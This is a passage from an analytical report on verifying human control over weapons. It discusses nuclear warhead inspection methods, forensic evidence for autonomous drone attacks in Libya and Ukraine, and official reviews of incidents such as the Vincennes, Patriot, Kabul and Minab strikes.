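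American and British specialists ran their own exercise in 2010 and 2011, in which two fictional nuclear powers negotiated both the equipment and the rules for using it (Hauck and Russell, 2016, *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise*). Confidence in the process was still easy to disrupt, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*. The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV), a larger group of countries, is more optimistic. Its *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* concludes that information barriers and agreed procedures offer a path to multilateral inspections, though tough challenges remain.

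### Why both sides must trust the device

An information barrier measures secret data and then hides it, so both sides have to trust its electronics. The host must be sure that the device does not store or transmit the data, a check known in arms control as certification. The inspector must be sure that the green light comes from a real measurement, which is called authentication.

The host's need to protect secrets conflicts with the inspector's need to trust the inspection device. If the inspector brings the device, the host will worry that it contains a hidden memory chip. If the host supplies it, the inspector will worry that it is rigged to always show compliance. Designing it together helps, but whoever stores it between inspections could tamper with it. After a measurement, the host may also refuse to let the inspector take the device away, in case it still contains secret data.

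Glaser, Barak and Goldston's method verifies a warhead without measuring its secret design. It compares the object in the container with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. A beam of neutrons passes through each object to a row of detectors behind it. Suppose a detector would count 1,200 neutrons with nothing in the way, but only 500 behind a thick part of the warhead. The host secretly loads that detector with 700 counts beforehand. After the measurement, it and every other detector show 1,200, so the inspector learns nothing about the warhead's shape.

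A fake that let 600 neutrons through would bring the total to 1,300 instead of the expected 1,200. The host could preload the fake's detectors with only 600 counts to correct this, but the inspector decides at random which set of detectors goes behind which object. If that set ends up behind the reference warhead, its total will be 1,100. With one reference and one fake, the host has an even chance of escaping detection in the first round. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50 percent after one round and 95 percent after five.

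*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) reports a test of the central idea at Princeton. The test used seven gel-filled detectors, in which neutrons turn tiny droplets into visible bubbles. These detectors have no electronics for a host to tamper with or an inspector to spy with. Blocks of aluminium and steel under a metal hood stood in for the warhead.

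The honest object gave the flat result that the theory predicts. The researchers then tested four fakes and caught three with near certainty: one with the blocks reversed from left to right, one with an extra steel block and one with a steel block missing. The fourth, which had an aluminium block in place of a steel one, was harder to detect. An honest object would produce a mismatch as large as this fake's about 1.3 percent of the time, so Philippe and colleagues recommend a stricter test or more measurements for such cases.

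This demonstration used seven detectors, one beam energy and one viewing angle, and it involved no nuclear material. Other groups have since tried methods based on different physics. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) reports an experiment in which a filter scrambles the neutron signal before it reaches the detector, so the equipment never records the secret in readable form.

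The secrecy also depends on the host behaving honestly. If the object is a fake, the mismatch reveals something about how it differs from the real warhead. That may deter cheating, but an honest host who loaded the detectors wrongly could also leak a secret.

Some of the procedure would carry over to engagement logs. Suppose the implementing organization wanted software to check 10,000 recordings at a defence ministry and report only how many showed an operator pressing the button. The computer running it would be an information barrier and would raise the same dispute over who supplies it. In the Princeton procedure, the inspector chooses which of the host's detectors to use and can take the others home for testing. An army could likewise offer ten identical computers and let inspectors pick one to use and take the other nine apart. If one of the ten were rigged, the inspectors would have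 a 90 percent chance of taking it apart, though they might still fail to recognise the fault.

A mathematical proof about a log needs less of this trust, because each government can check the proof on its own computer. But a sensor must first detect the launch and a console must record the approval, and both sides would have to trust those devices for the same reasons they have to trust a radiation detector.

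### The record and the attack

Every method of comparing warheads depends on a genuine reference warhead. If the host supplies fakes both as the reference and for inspection, they will all match. Inspectors can reduce that risk by choosing the reference themselves, for instance from a missile on active duty, where a state is unlikely to keep a dummy. They can then guard it all the way to the inspection site.

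An auditor reviewing an attack can only compare its record with other records, because the missile has already exploded and the operator's decision is in the past. Frankle and colleagues accept that no technology alone can ensure that a log matches real events. A random value protects a false record as well as a true one, and if a program signed an approval with an operator's key, the approval would still pass a zero-knowledge check.

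A proof about every logged firing would not reveal an attack that the army had left out of the log. To discover that attack, investigators would have to start from where the missile landed.

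## What behaviour, wreckage and captured weapons reveal

A drone attack can leave evidence that others can collect without the attacker's cooperation, even if the attacker leaves the attack out of its log. Witnesses may film the attack, military sensors may record the drone's movements and radio signals, and someone may pick up the wreckage. Kallenborn argues that arms control for autonomous weapons should concentrate on such evidence, since inspectors have so little to look for before an attack. Russia and Ukraine lose drones in huge numbers, so there is plenty of wreckage to study.

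### How an autonomous attack might look

Kallenborn would look for reactions faster than a person's, more drones acting separately than operators could control, and drones that adapt to events. Another sign is an attack that continues after jamming has cut the command link. All of these can also have innocent explanations.

A drone that turns towards a truck 0.3 seconds after the truck drives out of a barn may have reacted without its operator. A person needs about 0.25 seconds just to react to a flash of light. If the video takes 0.2 seconds to reach the operator and the command takes 0.1 seconds to return, an operator who first saw the truck as it came out would have needed at least 0.55 seconds to turn the drone. But the operator may have spotted the truck earlier on another drone's camera and already ordered the attack. The drone's software may also have been following a truck that the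 operator had chosen, in which case the fast turn followed a slower human decision. An army could hide this sign of autonomy by programming its drones to wait three seconds before each attack, although it would lose some of the speed that makes autonomy attractive.

For large attacks, observers can estimate how many operators the army would have needed. If 60 drones hit 60 moving vehicles within two minutes, and an operator needs at least 30 seconds to find and follow each vehicle, the army needed at least 15 operators (60 × 30 ÷ 120). An army could plausibly have that many, so the attack would be weak evidence that the drones picked targets without them. An attack of the same length by 6,000 drones would need at least 1,500 operators, which is much less plausible. Kallenborn points out that hundreds of drones could also fly preset GPS routes, which don't particularly worry arms control experts.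 Preset routes can explain hits on buildings and parked vehicles, but not hits on vehicles that moved after the routes were set.

If a convoy leaves the road and the drones follow it, that helps to rule out a preset route, because either a person or a program has reacted. An operator with a video link could have redirected the drones, so the change of course suggests autonomy only if observers have some reason to think that no operator could reach them.

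Jamming might provide that reason, but many drones are designed to finish an attack without their operator. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, explains that both Russia and Ukraine use AI for the "last mile", after a remote pilot has selected the target. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* likewise found that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Military Analyze Russian Drone Equipped with MV Tech* describes a Russian drone of this kind that Ukrainian jamming brought down in the Kherson region before it had locked on to a target. Had the jamming started a little later, the drone might have completed its attack and looked autonomous.

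Other drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming does not affect, so their operators can watch and steer them until impact.

The order of events can help separate these cases. Suppose jamming cuts a drone's radio link at 14:00, a truck enters the area for the first time at 14:03, and the drone chases and hits the truck at 14:05. If the drone had no cable or second radio, no operator could have chosen that truck. To establish this, observers would need a recording of the radio signals, video of the truck and synchronised clocks. They would also need to be sure the jamming blocked every frequency the drone could use.

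### Taking a drone apart

Drone forensics means examining recovered drones to find out how they worked and what they did. After making the explosive safe, investigators photograph and identify the parts. They then copy the memory, ideally without altering the original, and study the copy. Kallenborn says the data may include flight logs, altitudes, images and video. Organizations such as Conflict Armament Research already trace where the parts of recovered drones came from. Finding out how a drone selected its target also requires reverse engineering, which means examining the finished hardware and software to work out what each part does.

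| Finding | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Flight log | When the drone turned, changed mode or lost its link | What happened while logging was off |
| Stored images | What the camera saw before the attack | Whether an operator saw it too |
| A working receiver or cable connection | A person could have sent commands | Whether anyone did |
| No means of receiving commands | Nobody could control the drone in flight | Whether a person chose the target before launch |
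| AI chip | The drone could run recognition software | Whether the software navigated, tracked a chosen target or chose one itself |
| Recognition software | Which kinds of object the drone could find | Whether it waited for approval to attack |

If a drone has no means of receiving commands, that is strong evidence that nobody approved the attack during the flight. Kallenborn calls it strong evidence that the drone operated autonomously, but a drone that flies to coordinates entered before launch needs no receiver either, and its software doesn't select a target. Investigators therefore also need to know what the drone was programmed to find. They have a very good case for autonomous target selection if they find no receiver, no fixed aim point, and software that steers towards any vehicle it recognises.

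An AI chip is weak evidence that a drone was autonomous, because legal drones carry such chips too. Kallenborn thinks the absence of a chip would be strong evidence that a drone was not autonomous. That is reasonable for a drone that has to recognise trucks or people, though a small drone may be able to do so with an ordinary processor. It does not hold for a weapon that selects its own targets without needing to recognise images, such as Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1980s. The Harpy can circle for up to nine hours and dives onto any air-defence radar it detects.

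If investigators had an intact drone, they could run the no-approval test from weapons inspections in a laboratory. They would feed video of a truck to the drone's computer, send no commands, and see whether it tried to trigger the warhead. If it did, they would still need a flight log or similar evidence to show that the drone had attacked without approval on a particular day, because its owner might have used a different mode.

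Armies can make recovered drones much harder to examine. Examiners can compare a commercial drone with known parts and software, but they usually have no such reference for a military one. If the owner has encrypted the memory and the key is lost when the power goes off, investigators may be left with only the hardware. A self-destruct charge may destroy that too. Drones designed to explode destroy themselves when they work, so investigators learn most from those that fail to explode. These may not be typical, especially if they are test models.

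The people who recover a drone are usually enemies of the state that sent it, and they could tamper with the evidence by removing an antenna or planting a file. To reduce doubts, they could film the recovery, compute a hash of the memory immediately and let a neutral laboratory make its own copy. The hash would not reveal changes made before it was computed. Several intact drones found by different groups would be more convincing than one.

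### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target and explodes. An operator can fly it manually, or it can steer itself using its camera. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo on the country, described its use in 2020 by forces allied with the UN-recognised government in Tripoli. According to the panel, armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" attacked retreating troops of the rival commander Khalifa Haftar. It said the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

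The panel's claim was narrower than the interpretation in many news outlets, which was that a machine had killed people on its own initiative for the first time. The word "or" leaves open which weapon hit whom, and the second sentence describes what the Kargu-2 could do without a link, not whether the link was off during an attack. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) accordingly refers to a "possible use". The panel gave no date or place for any Kargu-2 attack and attributed no deaths specifically to the drone.

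The evidence was also thin. For its account of the fighting, the panel listed confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission, two published studies, its own analysis and social media commentary. The annex it cites for the Kargu-2 is an infographic. Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye* points out that the conflict and the pandemic had forced the panel to work mostly from a distance, and calls it doubtful that anyone could establish full autonomy without intercepting the drones' radio signals.

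The panel did far better at tracing arms transfers, which leave physical evidence. To show that the cargo ship *Bana* had secretly carried weapons to Tripoli, it used the ship's tracking data, a receipt for fuel delivered there on 29 January 2020, testimony from three crew members and photographs of howitzers on board. It also identified the Kargu-2 as a weapon that Turkey had transferred in breach of the embargo, but none of these methods can show whether an operator chose a target.

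Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reports that the manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone could carry out autonomous strikes. Yet STM had advertised "machine learning algorithms embedded on the platform" for use against vehicles and people, according to a Verge article reproduced in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Both statements could be true if the algorithms only follow a target that an operator has already picked. The advertisement may also have exaggerated, or the denial may have been false. STM's denial is also hard to reconcile with the Turkish defence agency's admission that the country's systems had the capability.

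Experts read the same paragraph differently. Kallenborn told The Verge that it "heavily implies" the drone had used machine learning to attack. Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer at King's College London, thought the drone could be used autonomously, but that nobody necessarily knew whether it had been. He also noted that artillery and long-range missiles had been used in the same fighting, which makes it hard to tell what caused any particular casualty. McDonald's reading seems safer. A recovered Kargu-2 would probably not have settled the matter by itself, because a drone that people can fly manually has a receiver even if they used it autonomously. Investigators would have needed its flight log or a recording of its radio link.

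### Two Russian drones

Investigators in Ukraine have had much more evidence. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence directorate published its findings on the V2U, a Russian attack drone first used in combat that February. According to Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, the directorate said the drone could "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence". It ran on a Jetson Orin, a small computer made by the American company Nvidia.

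But Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that the V2U also contained a mobile-internet router and a Ukrainian SIM card, through which an operator could fly it manually. The directorate suggested that the drone also used its computer to navigate under jamming, by comparing camera footage with stored pictures of the terrain. The published parts list therefore shows that the V2U could run recognition software, but not that the software chose the target in any particular attack.

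The V2U's behaviour suggests that it may choose its own targets. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert who has inspected recovered V2Us, described seven of them attacking the village of Velykyi Burluk in May 2025. He said they apparently detected vehicles near a parcel office and people at a market, formed a circle and then dived. They seemed to recognise one another by the colours painted on their wings. If so, they could coordinate their flight, but an operator watching through the mobile link might still have chosen the targets. Long War Journal describes autonomous target identification only as an assumption.

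CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system, partly because Ukrainian analysis of intercepted V2Us found none of the communication components an operator would need. This finding contradicts the earlier report of a router and SIM card. The two accounts may describe different versions, since Russia appears to have changed the design over time. Investigators should therefore examine the drone used in the attack in question rather than assume it had the same parts as others of its type.

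The second case offers better evidence. On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a cheap Russian drone that looks like a model aeroplane, killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Kramer reports that Ukrainian investigators found a Jetson Orin and no antennas. The memory was unencrypted, so they could read the stored terrain pictures and code listing the kinds of object the drone was trained to attack, such as propane tanks. They concluded that people had sent the drone to that petrol station and that its software would then choose the exact target. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* adds that about six drones flew together without emitting radio traffic, and that investigators had also recovered similar drones intact.

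An explosion can destroy an antenna, so the intact drones are better evidence that there was none. They would also show whether the drones had carried a spool of fibre-optic cable, the other obvious explanation for the radio silence. The missing antennas, the silence and the code are strong evidence that nobody steered the drones at the end of their flight and that they were built to pick out their own aim points.

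The evidence is weaker on what the software chose that day. The drone failed to clear an apartment building and hit a wall, so the propane tanks are only its most likely target. The human role is also open to argument. If Russian planners had picked those tanks beforehand and the software only had to find them, Russia could say that people had selected the target. If the planners had named only the petrol station and a class of objects, the drone would be autonomous under the UN expert group's definition. The code suggests the second possibility, but the mission orders would be better evidence.

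Almost all of these findings come from the Ukrainian side. Kramer's newspaper, *The New York Times*, photographed the computers in two other recovered drones, and Nvidia confirmed that they were Jetson Orins. This independently confirms the weakest finding, that the drones carried the chip. The code is surely better evidence that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI, though Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, called the chip "the best proof". *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* repeat the newspaper's account, so they don't independently confirm it.

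The investigators were also lucky that Russia had not encrypted the memory. Now that newspapers have reported the findings, Russia has a good reason to do so.

Autonomous attacks can also escape public notice for years. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) summarises a New Scientist report in which a Ukrainian manufacturer said that ten autonomous quadcopters, instructed to destroy everything they encountered, had killed two Russian soldiers near Bakhmut two years earlier. The attack became public through the manufacturer, who wants Ukraine to loosen its rules on autonomous targeting and so is not a neutral witness. Ten people could have flown ten quadcopters, so counting drones would not have exposed this attack or either of the Russian ones.

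### From suspicion to a request for records

Under Altmann's scheme, battlefield evidence can justify a request for the original recordings even if it does not prove a violation. He suggests that investigators could also interview witnesses and search the internet for signs of violations.

Even an unreliable sign would make such requests much more productive than a random audit. Suppose an army has logged 10,000 attacks, of which 100 were autonomous and the other 9,900 were legal. Suppose also that 60 of the autonomous attacks continued under jamming, as did 495 (5 percent) of the legal ones. If the organization requested 300 recordings at random from the full log, it would expect to find three violations, compared with about 32 if it requested 300 from the 555 attacks that continued under jamming. Most of those 555 attacks would still be legal, so the organization should use the sign to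 decide which recordings to request, not to accuse the army of a violation.

A request has to identify the attack, so the UN panel's paragraph on the Kargu-2, which gave no time or place, would not have been enough. The Zaporizhzhia attack has a date, an address and a recovered drone. If Russia were party to such a treaty, the organization could ask for the record of who approved that attack and what target they chose. A record with a matching hash might show that planners had marked the tanks themselves. If the log had no hash for the attack, Russia would have to explain why, whether or not the drone was autonomous.

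The state might offer to conduct its own inquiry instead, but a treaty could still require it to hand over the record by a fixed date. Otherwise the state could use an inquiry to delay its answer indefinitely.

States at war would be tempted to challenge hundreds of attacks, to burden the enemy or to learn how it fights. A treaty could limit how many requests each state makes a year and require at least two independent pieces of evidence, such as a radio recording and a recovered drone. Stricter conditions would protect armies from harassment, but they would also exclude attacks that left only fragments behind. Random audits would have to continue for that reason, and because suspicious attacks alone cannot show how common violations are across an army.

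## Official review after an incident

When an attack goes visibly wrong, the state that carried it out usually investigates first. It holds the recordings and can order the people involved to testify, so its review could produce better evidence about a human decision than wreckage can. But the state also decides how much of that evidence others may read, and it is often the party under suspicion.

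### The steps of an inquiry

Suppose a drone hits a bus, and the army says that operator 7 had approved an attack on a truck nearby. A competent review would work roughly as follows:

1. **Preserve the data.** Investigators collect the storage from the drone, the console and the command post before anyone uses the equipment again. They record each person who handles it and work only on copies.
2. **Align the clocks.** If the console's clock runs three seconds ahead of the drone's, an approval logged at 14:02:09 came before a launch that the drone logged at 14:02:07. Investigators can find the difference from an event that both devices recorded, such as the loss of the radio link.
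3. **Compare the records with testimony.** They interview witnesses separately, ideally before showing them any data, and set each statement beside what the machines recorded at that moment.
4. **Recover what the operator saw.** The system may have stored a clear picture of the bus that never appeared on the operator's screen.
5. **Establish authority.** They find out who could approve the attack, whether orders allowed it, and whether the drone could have fired without approval.

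### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 with about 290 people on board. The ship reported destroying an Iranian F-14 fighter that was descending through 7,800 feet at 445 knots. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) shows that almost all of the ship's report was wrong.

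The ship's combat system, Aegis, had recorded its radar tracks and many of its operators' button presses. A courier took the tapes to a naval laboratory in Virginia, which signed for them on 6 July and made copies. The data showed that the airliner had climbed all the way from take-off. It was flying at 13,500 feet and 383 knots when the first missile hit. Aegis had received only a civilian identification code from it.

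The investigators could explain some of the errors. One man remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the airliner passed through as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit. Another had seen a military code on his console. He had selected the airliner as it took off, but his equipment kept receiving signals from the area around the airport and could have picked up the code from a military aircraft on the ground.

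Three other crew members supported the officer who had reported a descent. Crew members shared voice circuits, and the investigators could not tell whether the three had reached that conclusion independently. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, called in a psychiatrist and a physiologist to help explain why the testimony differed so much from the tapes. Drawing on their work, he concluded that stress might have led an officer who was convinced he was tracking an F-14 to unconsciously distort the data to fit that belief.

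The investigators placed the first false report of a descent only 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire. If the clocks had been half a minute out, the investigators could not have said whether the report came early enough to influence him. They had to estimate some times because parts of the timeline came from memory.

Nobody disputed that a person had decided to fire. Captain Will Rogers turned the firing key about four minutes after he first heard of a possible threat. His regional commander had agreed to the engagement but had no usable data link to check the identification. The fourth step was the weak point because the investigators could not extract data from the display system that Rogers and his two senior advisers used, so they could not reconstruct what the three had done at their consoles.

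The reviewers also disagreed about how much the false report of a descent had influenced the decision. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the report "may have been pivotal" and censured the air-warfare officer who had passed it on without checking it. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely that this one report had determined the decision. The defense secretary sided with Crowe and had the censure withdrawn.

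The Pentagon published the 53-page report in August 1988, less than two months after the attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. Censors had removed most names, the rules of engagement and some intelligence. The report was still unusually useful because readers could compare the tapes with each operator's recollections, minute by minute. But the Navy had chosen what to include. In 1992 Crowe acknowledged on television that the cruiser had been in Iranian waters during the attack, which the public report had not disclosed.

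Outsiders also had to trust the Navy's account of the tapes. Critics had suspected that Aegis malfunctioned, and the Navy's own analysis found that it had not. If the ship had deposited a hash of the tapes that day, an outside body could later have confirmed that the laboratory used unaltered data.

### The Patriot losses

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had misclassified the aircraft as missiles. Of the cases here, this one bears most directly on whether a person decided at all. Patriot has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode, and in automatic mode its crew only supervises the system ("on the loop") (CNAS, 2017).

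By July 2003 an Army briefing had pointed to the operators' training. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reported that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied" after 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles. The commander of the Army's air-defence centre asked for a separate study of human performance. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory, which published the study, put the share of Patriot engagements that hit friendly aircraft at 18 percent. That matches two of 11 engagements, with the other nine against Iraqi missiles.

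The most senior public review came from the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defense secretary. Its task force met from August 2003 to June 2004 and heard from the Army's inspector general, Air Force investigators and Raytheon, which makes Patriot. It found that Patriot's operating procedure was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. This approach made sense for a barrage of missiles, but in Iraq the crews faced nine missiles among some 41,000 allied flights, and the system for identifying friendly aircraft worked very poorly. The task force recommended giving operators more control.

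The Pentagon classified the full report. SpaceNews reported that the board put a summary on its website in early March 2005, nearly two years after the losses. The summary's three pages of findings include no timeline and do not identify the mode each battery was in when it fired. The task force also admitted that there was "often insufficient data" to establish the exact causes. The public could learn from the summary that crews tended to trust the machine, but not whether anyone had decided on either launch. A foreign government trying to verify a human decision point would need evidence that the Pentagon either withheld or did not have.

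### The Kabul drone strike

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children. General Mark Milley, the country's most senior officer, called it "a righteous strike". The Intercept (2021) recalled that journalists on the ground soon contradicted the official account of who had died. On 17 September the military reversed itself, and Milley called the strike a "horrible tragedy", according to Coffee or Die, a military magazine.

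Central Command, which had carried out the Kabul drone strike, reviewed it first. Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* reports that the defense secretary then ordered another review from outside the strike planners' chain of command. That review reached broadly the same conclusions. A team under Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, examined the strike team's communications and the data and intelligence available to it (Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021)). Said's team interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of them directly involved, according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021).

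Said blamed errors in carrying out the strike, poor communication, and confirmation bias (the tendency to read new evidence as support for an existing belief). He found no violation of the law. CBS News reported that the footage showed a child in the compound two minutes before the launch, but that nobody noticed the child at the time. Said's team had weeks to study footage that the strike team had watched live. An auditor reviewing an engagement log should allow for the same difference in time, because a recording of the screen does not establish what the operator noticed.

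Said presented his findings on 3 November 2021, about two months after the strike. The Pentagon released a short fact sheet but classified the report to protect intelligence sources and methods. In December it announced that nobody would be punished. The public learned more only because The New York Times sued, obtaining the drone footage in 2022 and dozens of redacted pages from Central Command's investigation in 2023. Said's findings may well be right, but the Pentagon was asking outsiders to accept them after its first account of the strike had been false.

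### The school in Minab

A missile strike on a girls' school in the southern Iranian town of Minab directly raised the question of AI's role. It took place on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran. Iranian officials say it killed more than 175 children and teachers, while a UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead.

On 12 March, more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to the Pentagon, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). They asked whether anyone had used AI, including the Maven targeting system, to identify the school as a target, and whether a human had verified the target. Maven, built by Palantir, then included Anthropic's model Claude, which helped rank targets.

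The Pentagon has not publicly explained the Iran school strike. On 19 May a US commander said the investigation was nearing its end (Stewart and Zengerle, 2026), but lawmakers were still demanding the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026). On 22 November a Russian report drawing on The Atlantic still listed the cause as undisclosed (72news.ru, *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии*, 2026).

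Most public information about the incident comes from unnamed officials. They told Bloomberg that old intelligence and imagery had contributed to it, and that some staff relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag outdated information (Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*). Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. An analyst had reportedly noticed changes at the site in 2019, but recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the main target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says it is unclear whether anyone did an optional check of the intelligence behind the target.

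None of this establishes that software decided on the strike. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) draws the same distinction and quotes Central Command's position that humans kept the final decision on what to attack. Retired general David Petraeus also believes a person made the final call, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), but his belief is not evidence from the inquiry.

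The lawmakers' question about verification is the more useful one, but answering it would take more than a valid approval in a log. Investigators would have to recover what Maven displayed, including the age of the imagery, and find out who opened it. They would also need to preserve the software version used that day, since Palantir reportedly built new checking tools after the attack.

### Who should investigate

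| Reviewer | Access to evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of command | Every record, and witnesses who must obey orders | It may have caused the failure |
| Inspector general | Much the same, at some distance from the unit | Works for the same department |
| Court | Whatever it can compel, tested by opposing lawyers | Immunity and secrecy can end the case |
| Cleared independent board | Classified records, with outside expertise | The government may choose its members and censor its report |
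| International body | Evidence from the site and whatever states hand over | Usually cannot compel a state to cooperate |

Commanders will always have a part in the first step of a review because they can preserve evidence within hours, but they are poorly placed to take the last step because their own orders may be at issue. In another case from the Iran war, the US Army reviewed a drone attack that had killed six of its soldiers in Kuwait and concluded that it had made "every effort" to prevent casualties. The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) reports that this conclusion conflicted with sworn statements from some soldiers, and families want an outside investigation. The UN group's December 2025 draft would have left such investigations to each state's internal mechanisms.

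An inspector general is better, though Said still reported to the defense secretary and left any discipline to commanders. Courts are more independent but may never examine the facts. Relatives of Flight 655's passengers sued the American government and makers of Aegis. They lost in 1992 because an appeals court held that the law barred claims over wartime combat. Iran also sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, but the two governments settled in 1996 before the judges ruled on what had happened.

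An international body can publish findings that a government would prefer to hide. The UN mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the Minab strike was a war crime. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* notes that the United States denied the finding. The mission had no power to demand US targeting records.

The most promising option is probably a standing board whose members have security clearances, fixed terms and a legal right to the records. The Defense Science Board shows that outside experts can get classified briefings, but its Patriot task force included people from defence contractors, and the Pentagon controlled publication. A better board would have to publish a factual timeline by a deadline, with secrets removed. The implementing organization could then check that the records the board examined match the hashes deposited at the time of the attack.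 Foreign governments would still have to trust the board's interpretation of those records.

### Separating safety from blame

Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents. Any proceedings to decide blame should be separate. The country where the accident happened normally leads the investigation, but the countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft may each send a representative. Investigators should publish a final report, within a year if possible.

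Keeping the safety investigation separate from any prosecution encourages witnesses to be frank. An operator who routinely let software choose targets might admit it to safety investigators, but not to officers who could put the operator on trial. The US Air Force already has a similar arrangement for crashes, with a confidential safety investigation and a separate one whose report it can release.

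An inquiry under a weapons treaty has to decide whether a state broke its promise, which is a finding of blame. A treaty could protect what operators tell investigators and still hold their government responsible for the attack. Prosecutors who suspected a war crime would then have to gather their own evidence. This would sometimes let guilty people escape punishment, but without frank testimony the investigators might never learn that human approvals were a formality.

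Aviation's rules don't guarantee that a crash investigation will be independent. When Iranian air defences shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran in January 2020, Iran led the investigation because the crash happened on its territory.

### Attacks that nobody reviews

All these reviews followed harm that was hard to ignore: the destruction of an airliner and the deaths of allies and children. Kabul was also full of reporters at the time. A drone that destroyed a tank in an empty field without anyone's approval would not attract the same attention. The tank would be a lawful target, the attacking army would be pleased with the result, and the other side would have no obvious reason to think the attack was autonomous.

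Suppose an army makes 10,000 attacks, 100 of them unauthorized, and 1 percent of both the authorized and the unauthorized attacks cause enough visible harm to prompt a review. Investigators would examine 100 attacks, only one of them unauthorized, and the other 99 unauthorized attacks would go unnoticed. Even in that one case, they might investigate why the drone hit the wrong target and never ask whether anyone had approved the attack.

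A review of one attack also reveals little about others. According to Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*, Said repeatedly warned against generalizing about American drone strikes from the one in Kabul, which he considered very unusual.

Civil aviation authorities investigate serious incidents even when nobody is hurt, such as two airliners nearly colliding. A treaty could similarly require a review whenever a weapon fires without a matching approval, whatever it hits. Honest armies would then find faults before anyone was killed. An army that was hiding autonomous attacks would not report them, so inspectors would still need random audits and a way to find attacks missing from the log.

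## Human control of nuclear launch

Audits, hash checks and incident reviews all examine attacks that have already happened. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so an auditor would have no records of recent nuclear attacks to sample. The launch log would be empty both in a country where only the president can order a launch and in one whose computers will launch as soon as its radars detect 50 incoming missiles.

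Crews prepare test launches well in advance, and nobody orders them in response to a warning, so they don't show whether a human would make the launch decision in a real alert. False alarms also leave records, but there have been few serious ones, and the records would not reveal an automatic mode that was off at the time.

Records of a real launch would also come too late. Altmann's scheme for conventional weapons would let an army wait up to a year or so before handing over a recording, but an intercontinental missile reaches its target in about 30 minutes. Audits deter a government from cheating with drones because it expects to face its rivals and its own public afterwards, but a government that expects a nuclear war to destroy it has little reason to fear an audit.

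Command systems are also among a state's most closely guarded secrets. A rival that knew which bunkers and radio links carry a launch order could try to destroy them first to prevent retaliation. War on the Rocks cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare partly because verification conflicts with secrecy. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed its leaders. By most accounts a few officers in a bunker still had to decide whether to launch, but the system became public only after the Cold War.

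### From warning to launch

A launch in response to an attack would go through roughly five steps:

1. **Sensor.** Satellites and radars detect what may be missiles.
2. **Warning assessment.** Officers or software judge whether the attack is real and how large it is.
3. **Options.** Staff or software draw up possible responses.
4. **Order.** The national leader chooses one and gives the order.
5. **Release.** Crews check that the order is genuine and launch.

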